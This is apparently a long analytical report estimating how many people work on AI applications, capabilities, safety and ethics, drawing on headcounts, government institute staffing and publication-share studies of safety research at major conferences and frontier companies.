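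To reach this figure, two people read 585 LinkedIn profiles and marked whether each described a machine-learning researcher. The team used these judgements to choose keywords and to test language models that read profiles automatically. A statistical model then combined the keyword and language-model results into an estimate for each firm. On the test profiles, the final method recognised 79% of the researchers and rejected 92.6% of everyone else.

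Those error rates would be respectable in many settings, but they cause trouble when the people sought are so rare. Suppose someone ran a test with these error rates on all 3.27 million employees and counted the matches. It would wrongly flag about 242,000 people, and correctly flag fewer than 900 if the true total were 1,121. A standard correction subtracts the expected errors:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

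The sensitivity is 79%, and the false-positive rate is 7.4% of non-researchers. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate would move the corrected total by about 4,600 people, which is more than the top of the published range. Schons and colleagues used prior assumptions about how common researchers are in consultancies instead of this simple correction. This makes their estimate steadier but also ties it to those assumptions.

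The estimates depend heavily on the team's assumptions. The method estimated that nine of Anthropic's 2,000 employees were machine-learning researchers, with a range from 1 to 26. For Anthropic, the team had only keyword results, without language-model readings of individual profiles, and it applied assumptions suited to consultancies. The method also underestimated the numbers at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It produced high estimates for OpenAI and Mistral AI, a French model developer, when the team chose assumptions to suit them. Schons and colleagues acknowledge the failure and recommend different assumptions for frontier companies. The same problem is likely to affect other comparisons between frontier companies and ordinary software firms that rely on profiles.

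Eighty-one firms accounted for 79% of the estimated total of researchers, and the method detected none in 126 others. The 20 largest firms had about 400 researchers, a small share of their staff, while in a few firms researchers made up as much as 20%. The search was in English and relied on LinkedIn and a business database, so it probably missed firms outside Europe and North America. The definition also left out some capable people in related jobs, such as those who keep machine-learning systems running after release.

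A practical test gave some support to the profiles. The team approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside the 403, and eight went on to a three-day trial in summer 2025. Each had to write code that made a model unlearn selected information in stages, then connect it to an existing set of tests. Three companies scored above 90% and received a recommendation, two received a conditional one and three failed. The eight companies had applied for the work and are too few to represent the sector, but their results show that some consultancies can do demanding research engineering. Even the good ones preferred to have an outside expert set the direction. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also attempted the task, eight times each, and scored between 30% and 40%. Both models date from August 2025, so their scores don't show what agents can do now.

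### Why "AI workers" can mean thousands or millions

A report could truthfully say that the 403 firms in the consultancy study employ about a thousand AI researchers, or that these AI consultancies employ more than three million people.

| Who counts as an AI worker | Number |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers at the 403 consultancies | about 1,100 |
| All employees of Anthropic | about 5,300 |
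| Authors of NeurIPS 2025 papers | 25,677 |
| All employees of the 403 consultancies | about 3.27 million |

The number of application builders falls somewhere between these figures. They are the hardest group to count because their work has become part of ordinary programming. The American occupational classification has headings for software developers and for computer and information research scientists, but none for people who build products on someone else's model. A search for job advertisements that mention AI would find the programmer who connects a model to an insurer's claims system, but also an accountant whose employer wants familiarity with a chatbot.

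Part-time work widens the range further. If 5% of the consultancies' employees spent half their time building on AI models, there would be about 163,000 application builders, or 82,000 full-time equivalents. Both proportions are invented, but any total for this group depends on such assumptions, and changing 5% to 10% doubles the result. Claims that application builders outnumber researchers by a precise ratio usually depend on similar choices. It seems safe to conclude only that application building is a much larger occupation than capabilities research.

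### Whether application is where people are most needed

Some scholars think an even larger number of skilled people should work on applications. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption by organisations. The later stages are slow because a hospital or a bank has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy safety rules before it can benefit much from a better model. If they are right, one more capabilities researcher will often achieve less than one more person who can make existing models work in a hospital.

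Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, reaches a similar view from economic history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology when many ordinary engineers can adapt it to many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of science, but the United States had a broader base of mechanical engineers and gained more economically from new machinery. By this standard, a country's share of NeurIPS authors is a poor measure of its prospects in AI. The number of competent engineers in its factories and public services would matter more, but nobody counts them well.

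People who put frontier risks first reply that the timetable is wrong. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to speed up AI research itself, which could happen inside a few companies long before most of the economy has adapted. Anthropic's experience partly supports each side. Its employees adopted agents very quickly, as the first group would predict, although adoption is unusually easy at a company that makes the tools and employs many engineers. The bottleneck then moved to human attention and the organisation of work, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

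Another argument concerns neglect, which Karnofsky used to rank causes in 2016. Companies already compete to hire people who can sell and install AI, so a foundation or government that pays for more of them may add little. This argument is persuasive for frontier companies and large consultancies, but less so for a public hospital or a small manufacturer that cannot match their offers. Ding's case for broad engineering skill applies most clearly to employers like these.

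Application work and safety work can overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor want the organisations that use AI to handle many of the defences against accidents and misuse, since a model's developer cannot foresee every setting. A programmer at an insurer who adds human review for rejected claims, and a way for customers to appeal, is both building an application and reducing harm. In most headcounts, that programmer would appear only as a software developer.

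## Counting people in safety and ethics

Safety research has few enough employers that one person could list most of them by name, which would be impractical for application building. The main estimates of its size therefore add up the staff of each organisation. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised an earlier estimate of 300 full-time equivalents to about 400. Hilton wrote for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and counted only people working directly to prevent an existential catastrophe.

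A more detailed count from September 2025 is much higher, with about 600 FTEs in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The headcounts in EA Crux Project's wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* come from these figures.

### How the 2025 count worked

The analyst who made the 2025 count used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites. The technical list had 70 entries, ranging from teams at large companies to researchers working alone. The non-technical list had 45, including think tanks, campaign groups and government offices.

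The analyst then estimated each organisation's FTEs by looking at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work and making an intuitive guess. The analyst counted only part of any organisation with wider interests. Google DeepMind, for example, counted as 30 FTEs for technical safety and 10 for governance.

Finally, the analyst added up the FTEs at all the organisations active in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals. An exponential curve fitted the technical staff best:

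FTEs in year *t* = FTEs in 2010 × (1 + *g*)^(*t* − 2010)

Here *g* is the annual growth rate, which came out at 21%. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year. The number of non-technical staff followed a straight line fairly well, growing by an average of roughly 30% a year. With straight-line growth, the percentage rate falls as the total rises.

The same analyst had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022, so the field appears to have almost tripled in three years. But many organisations first listed in 2025 had already been working in the field. The last column of this table shows the total 2025 staff estimate for all listed organisations that already existed in 2022.

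| | Estimate made in 2022 | Count made in 2025 | 2022 total using the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | about 600 | about 400 |
| Non-technical | 100 | about 500 | almost 300 |
| **Total** | **400** | **about 1,100** | **about 700** |

The recalculated totals are rough because they assume that no organisation changed size between 2022 and 2025. They still suggest that much of the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical staff came from counting more organisations.

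### What readers found wrong with it

Readers soon noticed that the technical list included Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The analyst agreed that this was a mistake. Removing either row lowers the technical total by less than 7%.

The growth rate has a more serious problem, because the analyst gave each organisation its 2025 size for every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. This method gives a total of about 50 people for 2015, but a reader who was around the field then remembered 30 at most. Growth from 50 people in 2015 to 600 in 2025 averages 28% a year, and growth from 30 averages 35%. Another reader compared the 21% rate with growth of perhaps 30–40% a year in capabilities research and concluded that safety was falling behind, but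 that gap may be largely a result of the method.

The count also included few people at frontier companies: 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together they made up about a seventh of the technical total. The analyst looked for teams that worked on safety or interpretability full-time, so the count left out engineers who spent, say, two days a week on safety. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

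The list had a similar problem with universities. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley estimated that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 on the list. The same person pointed out that many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation, and that several Chinese institutes were missing from the list.

Other errors made the count too high. The list included 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that also covers ethics and the humanities. A staff member thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI. The technical list also included 20 FTEs at MATS, which trains safety researchers, although running a training programme is not research.

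Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from revisions to earlier figures. The 2022 count put technical staff in 2016 at under 50, and the 2025 count put them at over 100. If each new count finds people whom earlier counts missed, the current one is probably missing people too. The reader suggested an undercount of 50–100%, which would put the true technical total between 900 and 1,200. The analyst replied that part of the revision came from a change of method, since the earlier model had assumed that organisations started with one person and grew steadily. That weakens the extrapolation, but the gaps at companies and universities remain.

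The highest estimate is much less precise. According to EA Crux Project, 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks once researchers at large companies and universities are included. That figure differs from 1,100 mostly because of who is counted, so the two don't show a trend.

No comparable count for 2026 appears to have existed by late April of that year. The 2025 total is probably out of date, because research fellowships alone expected to train more than 2,000 people in 2026.

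### Safety staff at four companies

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to measure the part of the field that the 2025 count covered worst. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) called the result a rough estimate and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, puts the tally at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

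Mentat points out that the tally leaves "safety" undefined. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff could all qualify. Mentat adds that Olson did not disclose the counting method, so a later tally may not be comparable.

The companies in the average also differ widely. Mentat gives roughly 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that month, so safety staff would make up about 4.4% of its workforce.

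Olson's tally suggests that the 2025 count missed a lot of company staff. The 2025 count included 85 technical FTEs across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while Olson's total for those three and xAI was 373. Replacing the 85 with 373 would raise the technical total from about 600 to almost 900, close to the bottom of the range that the critical reader proposed. This is a rough check, because the companies grew in the six months between the counts and Olson may have included people who do no technical research.

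The 3.4% share is often more misleading than the count of 373 people. It compares safety staff with all employees, including salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, so it falls whenever a company expands its sales team. If 3,000 of the 11,000 employees did research, including all 373 safety staff, safety's share of research staff would be about 12%. The 3,000 is invented because the companies do not publish a comparable figure, but a headline could use either percentage to describe the same workforce.

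### How growth rates change the share

Safety staff can increase every year and still become a smaller part of a company. If *s* is the starting share, *g* the growth rate of safety staff and *r* the growth rate of everyone else, then:

share after *t* years = *s*(1 + *g*)^*t* ÷ [*s*(1 + *g*)^*t* + (1 − *s*)(1 + *r*)^*t*]

If safety staff at the four companies grew by 21% a year, as in the 2025 count, and the rest of the workforce grew by 35% a year, safety's share of the workforce would fall from 3.4% to 2.0% in five years. The number of safety staff would rise from 373 to about 970, and the whole workforce would grow from 11,000 to about 48,600.

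| Starting share | Annual growth in safety staff | Annual growth in other staff | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 21% | 35% | 2.0% |
| 6.8% | 21% | 35% | 4.0% |
| 3.4% | 21% | 30% | 2.4% |
| 3.4% | 28% | 35% | 2.6% |
| 3.4% | 35% | 35% | 3.4% |
| 3.4% | 40% | 35% | 4.1% |

Doubling the starting count roughly doubles the final share but leaves the decline almost unchanged. An undercount therefore affects estimates of how many safety staff there are much more than conclusions about whether their share is falling. Whether the share rises or falls depends only on which group grows faster, and the evidence on that is poor. The 21% rate comes from a list of mostly small organisations and probably understates their growth, while the 35% rate is a round figure from the middle of one reader's guessed range.

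Recent growth at frontier companies has been much faster than 35%. If the rest of the workforce doubled in a year while safety staff grew by 21%, safety's share would drop to 2.1%. Companies can't keep doubling for long, but one such year would reduce the share almost as much as five years at the slower rates.

By the same formula, safety staff would reach 10% of the workforce in five years if their number grew by about 70% a year, to roughly 5,300, while the rest of the workforce grew by 35% a year. That is several times the whole field's total in the 2025 count, so a company that promised such a share would probably have to retrain existing staff or widen its definition of safety.

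### Government institutes

Staff figures disagree even for the best-known government institute, Britain's AI Security Institute, although public bodies with few employees should be easier to count than companies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May published in The Star, gives the institute roughly 100 employees. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, and also has policy, operations and strategy teams. Another page on its website still gave "over 30 technical staff" while showing a post from December 2025. Anyone who used that page would have missed at least two-thirds of the technical staff.

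The 2025 field count had listed the same institute as having 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. The analyst relied heavily on staff pages, so similar errors may affect the counts for many smaller organisations that update their websites less often.

Figures for other countries are even less reliable. veda.ng, a personal website, lists 125 people at the European AI Office and around 23 at Japan's institute, which plans to double in size. The 2025 count included only 50 FTEs for the European office, perhaps because some of its staff don't work on safety.

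| Institute | Staff | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | roughly 100 in total, or more than 100 technical staff alone | press report; the institute's own website |
| European AI Office | 125 | personal website |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | around 23 | personal website |
| US centre | 10 FTEs on safety in 2025 | outside guess in the 2025 field count |

The American centre has changed its name twice since 2023 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls it "tiny" and says that staff have left. A director hired in April lost the job within days, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The 2025 estimate could easily be wrong by now.

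Governments also find it hard to expand these teams. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that government AI safety teams do not grow as fast as private AI research. It cites rigid promotion structures and security clearance rules that can keep out experts who have not lived in Britain for long. Pay is another obstacle, since most staff at the British institute can earn no more than £145,000 a year.

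It is hard to judge what an institute can do from the size of its staff. The European AI Office has been able to fine the providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Britain's institute has no regulatory power and depends on companies agreeing to share their models, although The Star reports that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The combined number of public employees at the two would be a poor measure of how closely governments supervise AI.

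### Why ethics staff are harder to count

There seems to be no count of ethics researchers comparable to the 2025 safety count, which included some of them under non-technical safety. AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both study the effects of AI on people and society, had 15 FTEs each. Together with the Leverhulme Centre, they made up about 11% of the non-technical total. Adding a separate estimate for ethics to the safety count's 1,100 would therefore count these people twice.

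The gap exists partly because safety organisations have a use for a headcount. Hilton's estimate appears in a section on neglectedness, one of the criteria Karnofsky used to rank causes, and counting the people working on a problem is an obvious way to judge how neglected it is. Ethics researchers more often argue from the harm itself or from the rights of the people affected, which they can do without a headcount.

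Ethics work is also spread over more occupations than safety work. Safety researchers usually work in machine-learning teams or specialist non-profits, while the people who study or reduce AI's everyday harms include sociologists, labour lawyers, privacy officers, hospital administrators and bank compliance staff. Many of them do this work for only part of the week. If 5,000 compliance officers each spent one day a week checking automated decisions for bias, they would add up to 1,000 FTEs, nearly as many as the whole 2025 safety count. The figure of 5,000 is hypothetical, but no survey rules it out.

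Company figures have the same difficulty. Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) reported that nearly 350 of its people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. Depending on how much time the rest spent on it, the total could be anywhere from a little over 129 full-time equivalents to almost 350. Microsoft's term "responsible AI" also covers safety and security, so the number of ethics staff was lower by an unknown amount.

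Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite 12,500 jobs in Britain's AI assurance sector, which tests, audits or certifies AI systems. They describe the sector as ranging from think tanks to companies that evaluate models. The figure is more than eleven times the 2025 estimate for safety staff worldwide.

Britain's 12,500 assurance jobs are eleven times the worldwide count of safety researchers, but they cover more than safety research. An assurance firm may check a recruitment tool for discrimination, a credit model for accuracy or a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and its payroll presumably includes sales and office staff. The jobs are useful evidence that companies will pay for someone to check their systems. They don't measure the number of ethics researchers, because an auditor hired to certify a product seldom gets to ask whether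 anyone should build it.

A better count would start from tasks instead of organisations. Researchers could ask a sample of employers how many hours their staff spent on fairness testing, privacy, appeals against automated decisions and the effects of AI on workers. This survey would cost more than visiting 70 websites, and it would depend on employers replying. But it would count hospital administrators who do this work as well as professors, and it would show whether a company stopped the work when it closed the team responsible for it.

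### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied with a version of the distraction argument, the ethics side's long-standing complaint that safety research draws attention away from present harms. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulation to hold companies responsible for these harms now. On this view, talk of machines escaping human control also makes the products sound more powerful and their makers less accountable.

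Crowding out is easiest to see inside a single organisation with one budget and one list of priorities, and Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest example. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports that when the government renamed the institute from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, it dropped bias, copyright and freedom of speech as areas of focus. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, objected. The institute then set out to hire experts on AI-enabled cybercrime.

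The institute's example only partly supports the complaint. The institute shifted its focus from bias to national security, which includes crimes that people already commit with AI, so the choice was not simply between present and future harms. It also still studies some social questions, such as how AI systems might influence people's views, and The Star describes its finding that chatbots can swing political opinions. But a person denied a loan by a biased system has less reason than before to expect help from the institute.

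Safety researchers usually reply that they and ethics researchers do not compete for the same resources. Both groups are small compared with the companies' other staff, and they have had largely separate donors and employers. A university ethics department does not lose a post because a non-profit hires an interpretability researcher. Some work also helps both groups, such as access for outside auditors and rules requiring companies to report accidents.

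In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether drawing the public's attention to one kind of AI risk leaves less attention for others. They showed headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. People were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

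This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people who hear about extinction risk stop caring about discrimination. It is much weaker evidence about ministers, editors and research directors, who have a limited number of posts to fill and meetings to hold. A minister can worry about both problems and still assign all new staff to one.

Headcounts could help settle whether safety work crowds out ethics work if they covered ethics as well as they cover safety. If crowding out were happening, the organisations adding safety posts would also be cutting ethics posts or not creating them. If organisations expanded or cut both together, competition with product and capabilities teams would be a likelier explanation.

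## Tracking the shift through publications

Published papers give the longest consistent record of how AI research divides. The main headcounts of safety staff go back only a few years, and their methods changed between editions. A paper's title, abstract, date and authors stay on record, so a researcher can apply a new definition of safety to a decade of papers.

Like the conference author lists, papers miss most application builders and whatever frontier companies keep private, which includes some safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a defence can help attackers defeat it, and that a safety technique may also help competitors build better products. Sometimes researchers don't want to write a paper. Counting papers also gives a doctoral student's first paper the same weight as three years of work by a large team.

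### The 2% estimate and its successors

The research tracker ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* covers about 1.2 million English-language AI articles from those years. Safety research grew by 315% over the period, compared with 121% for AI research as a whole, but started from a very small base. The news outlet Semafor, which first reported the 2% figure, put safety at 5% of American papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021.

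Semafor also pointed out that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which funds safety research and might welcome evidence that the field is neglected. But ETO is unlikely to have deliberately understated safety's share of research, since it used a broad definition and a narrower one would have given an even lower share.

ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still about 2% of AI research. ETO has since changed the period it covers to 2019–2024.

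| Authors' country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety's share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |

These figures also give a rough worldwide estimate. According to ETO, 21% of safety articles had an American author, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation for all AI articles, 14% of which had an American author, gives nearly 1.9 million. Safety articles would then make up about 3% of the total.

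The change from 2% to 3% is poor evidence of growth, because ETO revised its database in between. In the previous edition, about 13,500 safety articles (30% of 45,000) had American authors. The new edition has only 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024 and American safety output grew over the period. The revision is the most likely cause, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations. Growth rates within the new edition are a better guide, and they imply that safety's share of AI articles rose by about a quarter in the United States and roughly doubled in China between 2019 and 2024.

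### Papers at three leading conferences

A study from 2026 found much faster growth at the conferences where machine-learning researchers most want to publish. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes:

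- AI safety, which here means risks from frontier models and from systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability;
- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

Every paper had to go into one of these classes, so "general capabilities" presumably includes mathematical theory and other work that does little to improve the best models. The papers outside the safety class are therefore a poor measure of capabilities research.

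The model placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. It then sorted them into 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to each.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
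| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share rose about 25-fold. The conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout, so looser selection does not explain the rise. The steepest increase came between 2023 and 2024, which fits the time researchers would have needed to write and submit papers after ChatGPT's release. Part of the increase comes from the definition, since there were few frontier models to study in 2019.

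The 25-fold increase is also sensitive to small errors because it starts from only nine papers in 2019. If the classifier had missed another nine that year, the increase would be about 12-fold. That would still be large, and the rise since 2023 does not depend on such small numbers.

Including NeurIPS 2026 would probably change the 8.3% share little, because the three conferences have had similar shares. But if NeurIPS 2026 accepted more than 5,000 papers, as the 2025 meeting did, the same share would add over 400 safety papers to the 999.

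Six subfields account for 89% of the safety papers:

| Subfield | What researchers do | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
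| Safeguards | Build protections against harmful use | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems whose work is hard for people to check | 164 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Some topics that safety researchers often discuss hardly appear. Nine papers were on control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm), five were on "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the result), and two were on the welfare of AI systems.

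The safety total also depends on the sorting rule. A stricter rule might exclude alignment training, which would lower the total to 1,871 papers, or 3.4%.

The study's main limitation is that it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It therefore presents the figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the whole safety field. If a safety group starts submitting its blog posts to ICML, the count will rise even if the group does no more research. The researchers also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but found that language models did this poorly, so some of the 2,328 papers may have only a loose connection to catastrophe. The count also does not clearly separate safety from reliability research.

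### Who writes the new safety papers

Most of the growth has come from people outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The team behind the three-conference study searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then had a language model check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to someone on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. (Another 45 papers from that year had changed title and could not be matched to a full text.)

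Five out of nine is too small a sample to establish a trend, but the totals show a change in the same direction. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a link. In the years before 2026, about 450 of 1,350 papers had one, or a third, compared with about 150 of 950, or 16%, in 2026. The share with a link has therefore roughly halved, although the number of linked papers keeps growing.

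The team estimates that its search missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure from 16% to about 17%, so missed affiliations alone cannot explain the fall. The search could find only organisations already on the team's list, so it may also have missed new safety groups, which would be a more serious problem.

The ranking of organisations depends on how one assigns credit. MATS led 48 papers, the Canadian institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. If one counts every paper with at least one affiliated author, Google DeepMind comes first among the companies with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Company researchers evidently join many projects that other people lead. The team also credited universities and non-profits more generously than companies, which probably helped Mila.

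Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers (about 5% of the total), the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Most of this research therefore either had other funding or did not credit a safety donor.

These results also suggest that the headcounts miss a group too large to ignore, because they list only dedicated organisations. If we guess that each of the 804 papers from 2026 without a link took six months of one person's time, together they would represent about 400 full-time equivalents, equal to two-thirds of the technical safety staff in the 2025 count.

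### Ethics and fairness papers

The three-conference study reports yearly figures only for safety and leaves out the conferences where ethics researchers mainly publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 833 papers at AIES and 942 at FAccT since 2018, a total of 1,775, compared with the 2,328 safety papers. Ethics conferences are still small compared with the general ones, and supplied 2.5% of the 69,290 papers that *Whose Safety?* collected from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025.

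The best available series for ethics comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI statistics. It uses keywords to find "responsible AI" papers at AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. It counted 1,521 for 2025, up from 1,278 for 2024 and 329 for 2019. A paper can count under more than one topic.

| Year | Fairness and bias | Security and safety |
|---|---|---|
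| 2021 | 150 | 215 |
| 2022 | 169 | 285 |
| 2023 | 212 | 276 |
| 2024 | 408 | 521 |
| 2025 | 462 | 641 |

Papers on both topics roughly tripled in four years. In that time the number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew about 2.6-fold, so fairness research seems to have at least kept pace with the field. These numbers offer little support for the view that safety has crowded out ethics. They don't show whether this has happened inside companies, because most of the papers could have come from universities.

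Stanford HAI also reports that responsible AI has stayed at about 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019, even though safety's share rose 25-fold at three of the same conferences. The keywords used to identify responsible-AI papers probably miss much of the newer safety research. They match only 67% of papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES, though both conferences exist to discuss the effects of AI on society, and a list drawn up for "fairness" and "explainability" may easily miss a paper on scheming or red-teaming. Another possible explanation is that safety papers replaced other kinds of responsible-AI research, but the fairness figures make this unlikely.

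### What the companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) tried to measure the safety share of research at three frontier companies. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which began in 2023. Finke had Gemini Flash 3 estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

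Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke had not expected the fall at Anthropic, given its reputation, and concluded that the reputation mostly reflects the company's output around 2023. Finke also suggested, more charitably, that the teams behind products such as Claude Code may have begun to publish more.

Readers of the study soon noticed that Finke's program had not searched a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. As a hypothetical example, if 30 of the 86 posts had been about safety and the other site had held 30 more safety posts, the share would have been 52% instead of 35%. The omission could by itself make the safety share appear to fall if researchers moved their posts to the second site over time. Finke agreed that a new version should include that site.

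The units also differ, as Finke acknowledged. An entry in a paper index takes less editorial effort than a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI appears to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research on biology, weather and other sciences, which lowers its safety share but has little to do with how it divides its work on language models. The companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so even the ranking is doubtful.

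The hardest objection to answer is that frontier companies rarely publish research that makes their best models stronger. One reader argued that no public data could therefore show what fraction of language-model research goes to safety. Finke replied that successful results should appear after about six months. The evidence since then mostly favours the reader, though Finke's assumption may once have been fair. Stanford HAI reports that companies now produce over 90% of notable models, and that the most capable models are the least transparent. If companies hold back capabilities research and publish safety research, publication counts will overstate safety's share of the work.

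*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2024) found that only 34.5% of 519 firms active in AI research published anything on responsible AI between 2010 and 2022. The paper's keyword search tends to overcount, so the true share is probably lower. Companies also covered a narrower range of topics than universities did, with a few exceptions such as IBM, Google and Microsoft.

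*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence on large companies, based on 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A language model classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The study divided credit for joint papers among institutions in proportion to their number of authors. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

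The companies' research was mostly about aligning and testing models before release. Academics had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The companies had the equivalent of eight papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities. Only four papers in the collection dealt with the moderation and filtering systems that companies put around their models.

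The 4% figure probably understates the attention companies give to these problems. The medical search used keywords such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper on diagnosis that contained none of them. General research on making models more truthful may also help doctors without mentioning them. But the comparison with universities used the same keywords for both, and it suggests that companies leave much of the study of everyday harm to university researchers, who cannot see how customers use the products.

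### Why 2%, 4.2% and 8.3% can all be right

The 2% in an older report and the 8.3% in a newer one do not show that safety's share has quadrupled, because the two figures are based on different definitions and different collections of papers.

| Safety's share | What counts | Which papers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2% | Safety, broadly defined | English-language AI articles | 2017–2022 | ETO |
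| about 3% | The same | The same, after revision of the database | 2019–2024 | Calculated from ETO |
| 0.7% | Mainly frontier risks and misalignment | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2019–2022 | Calculated from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |
| 4.2% | The same | The same | 2019–2026 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |
| 8.3% | The same | ICLR and ICML | 2026 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |
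| 6.3% | Safety and ethics together | Twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | Calculated from Roytburg and Miller |

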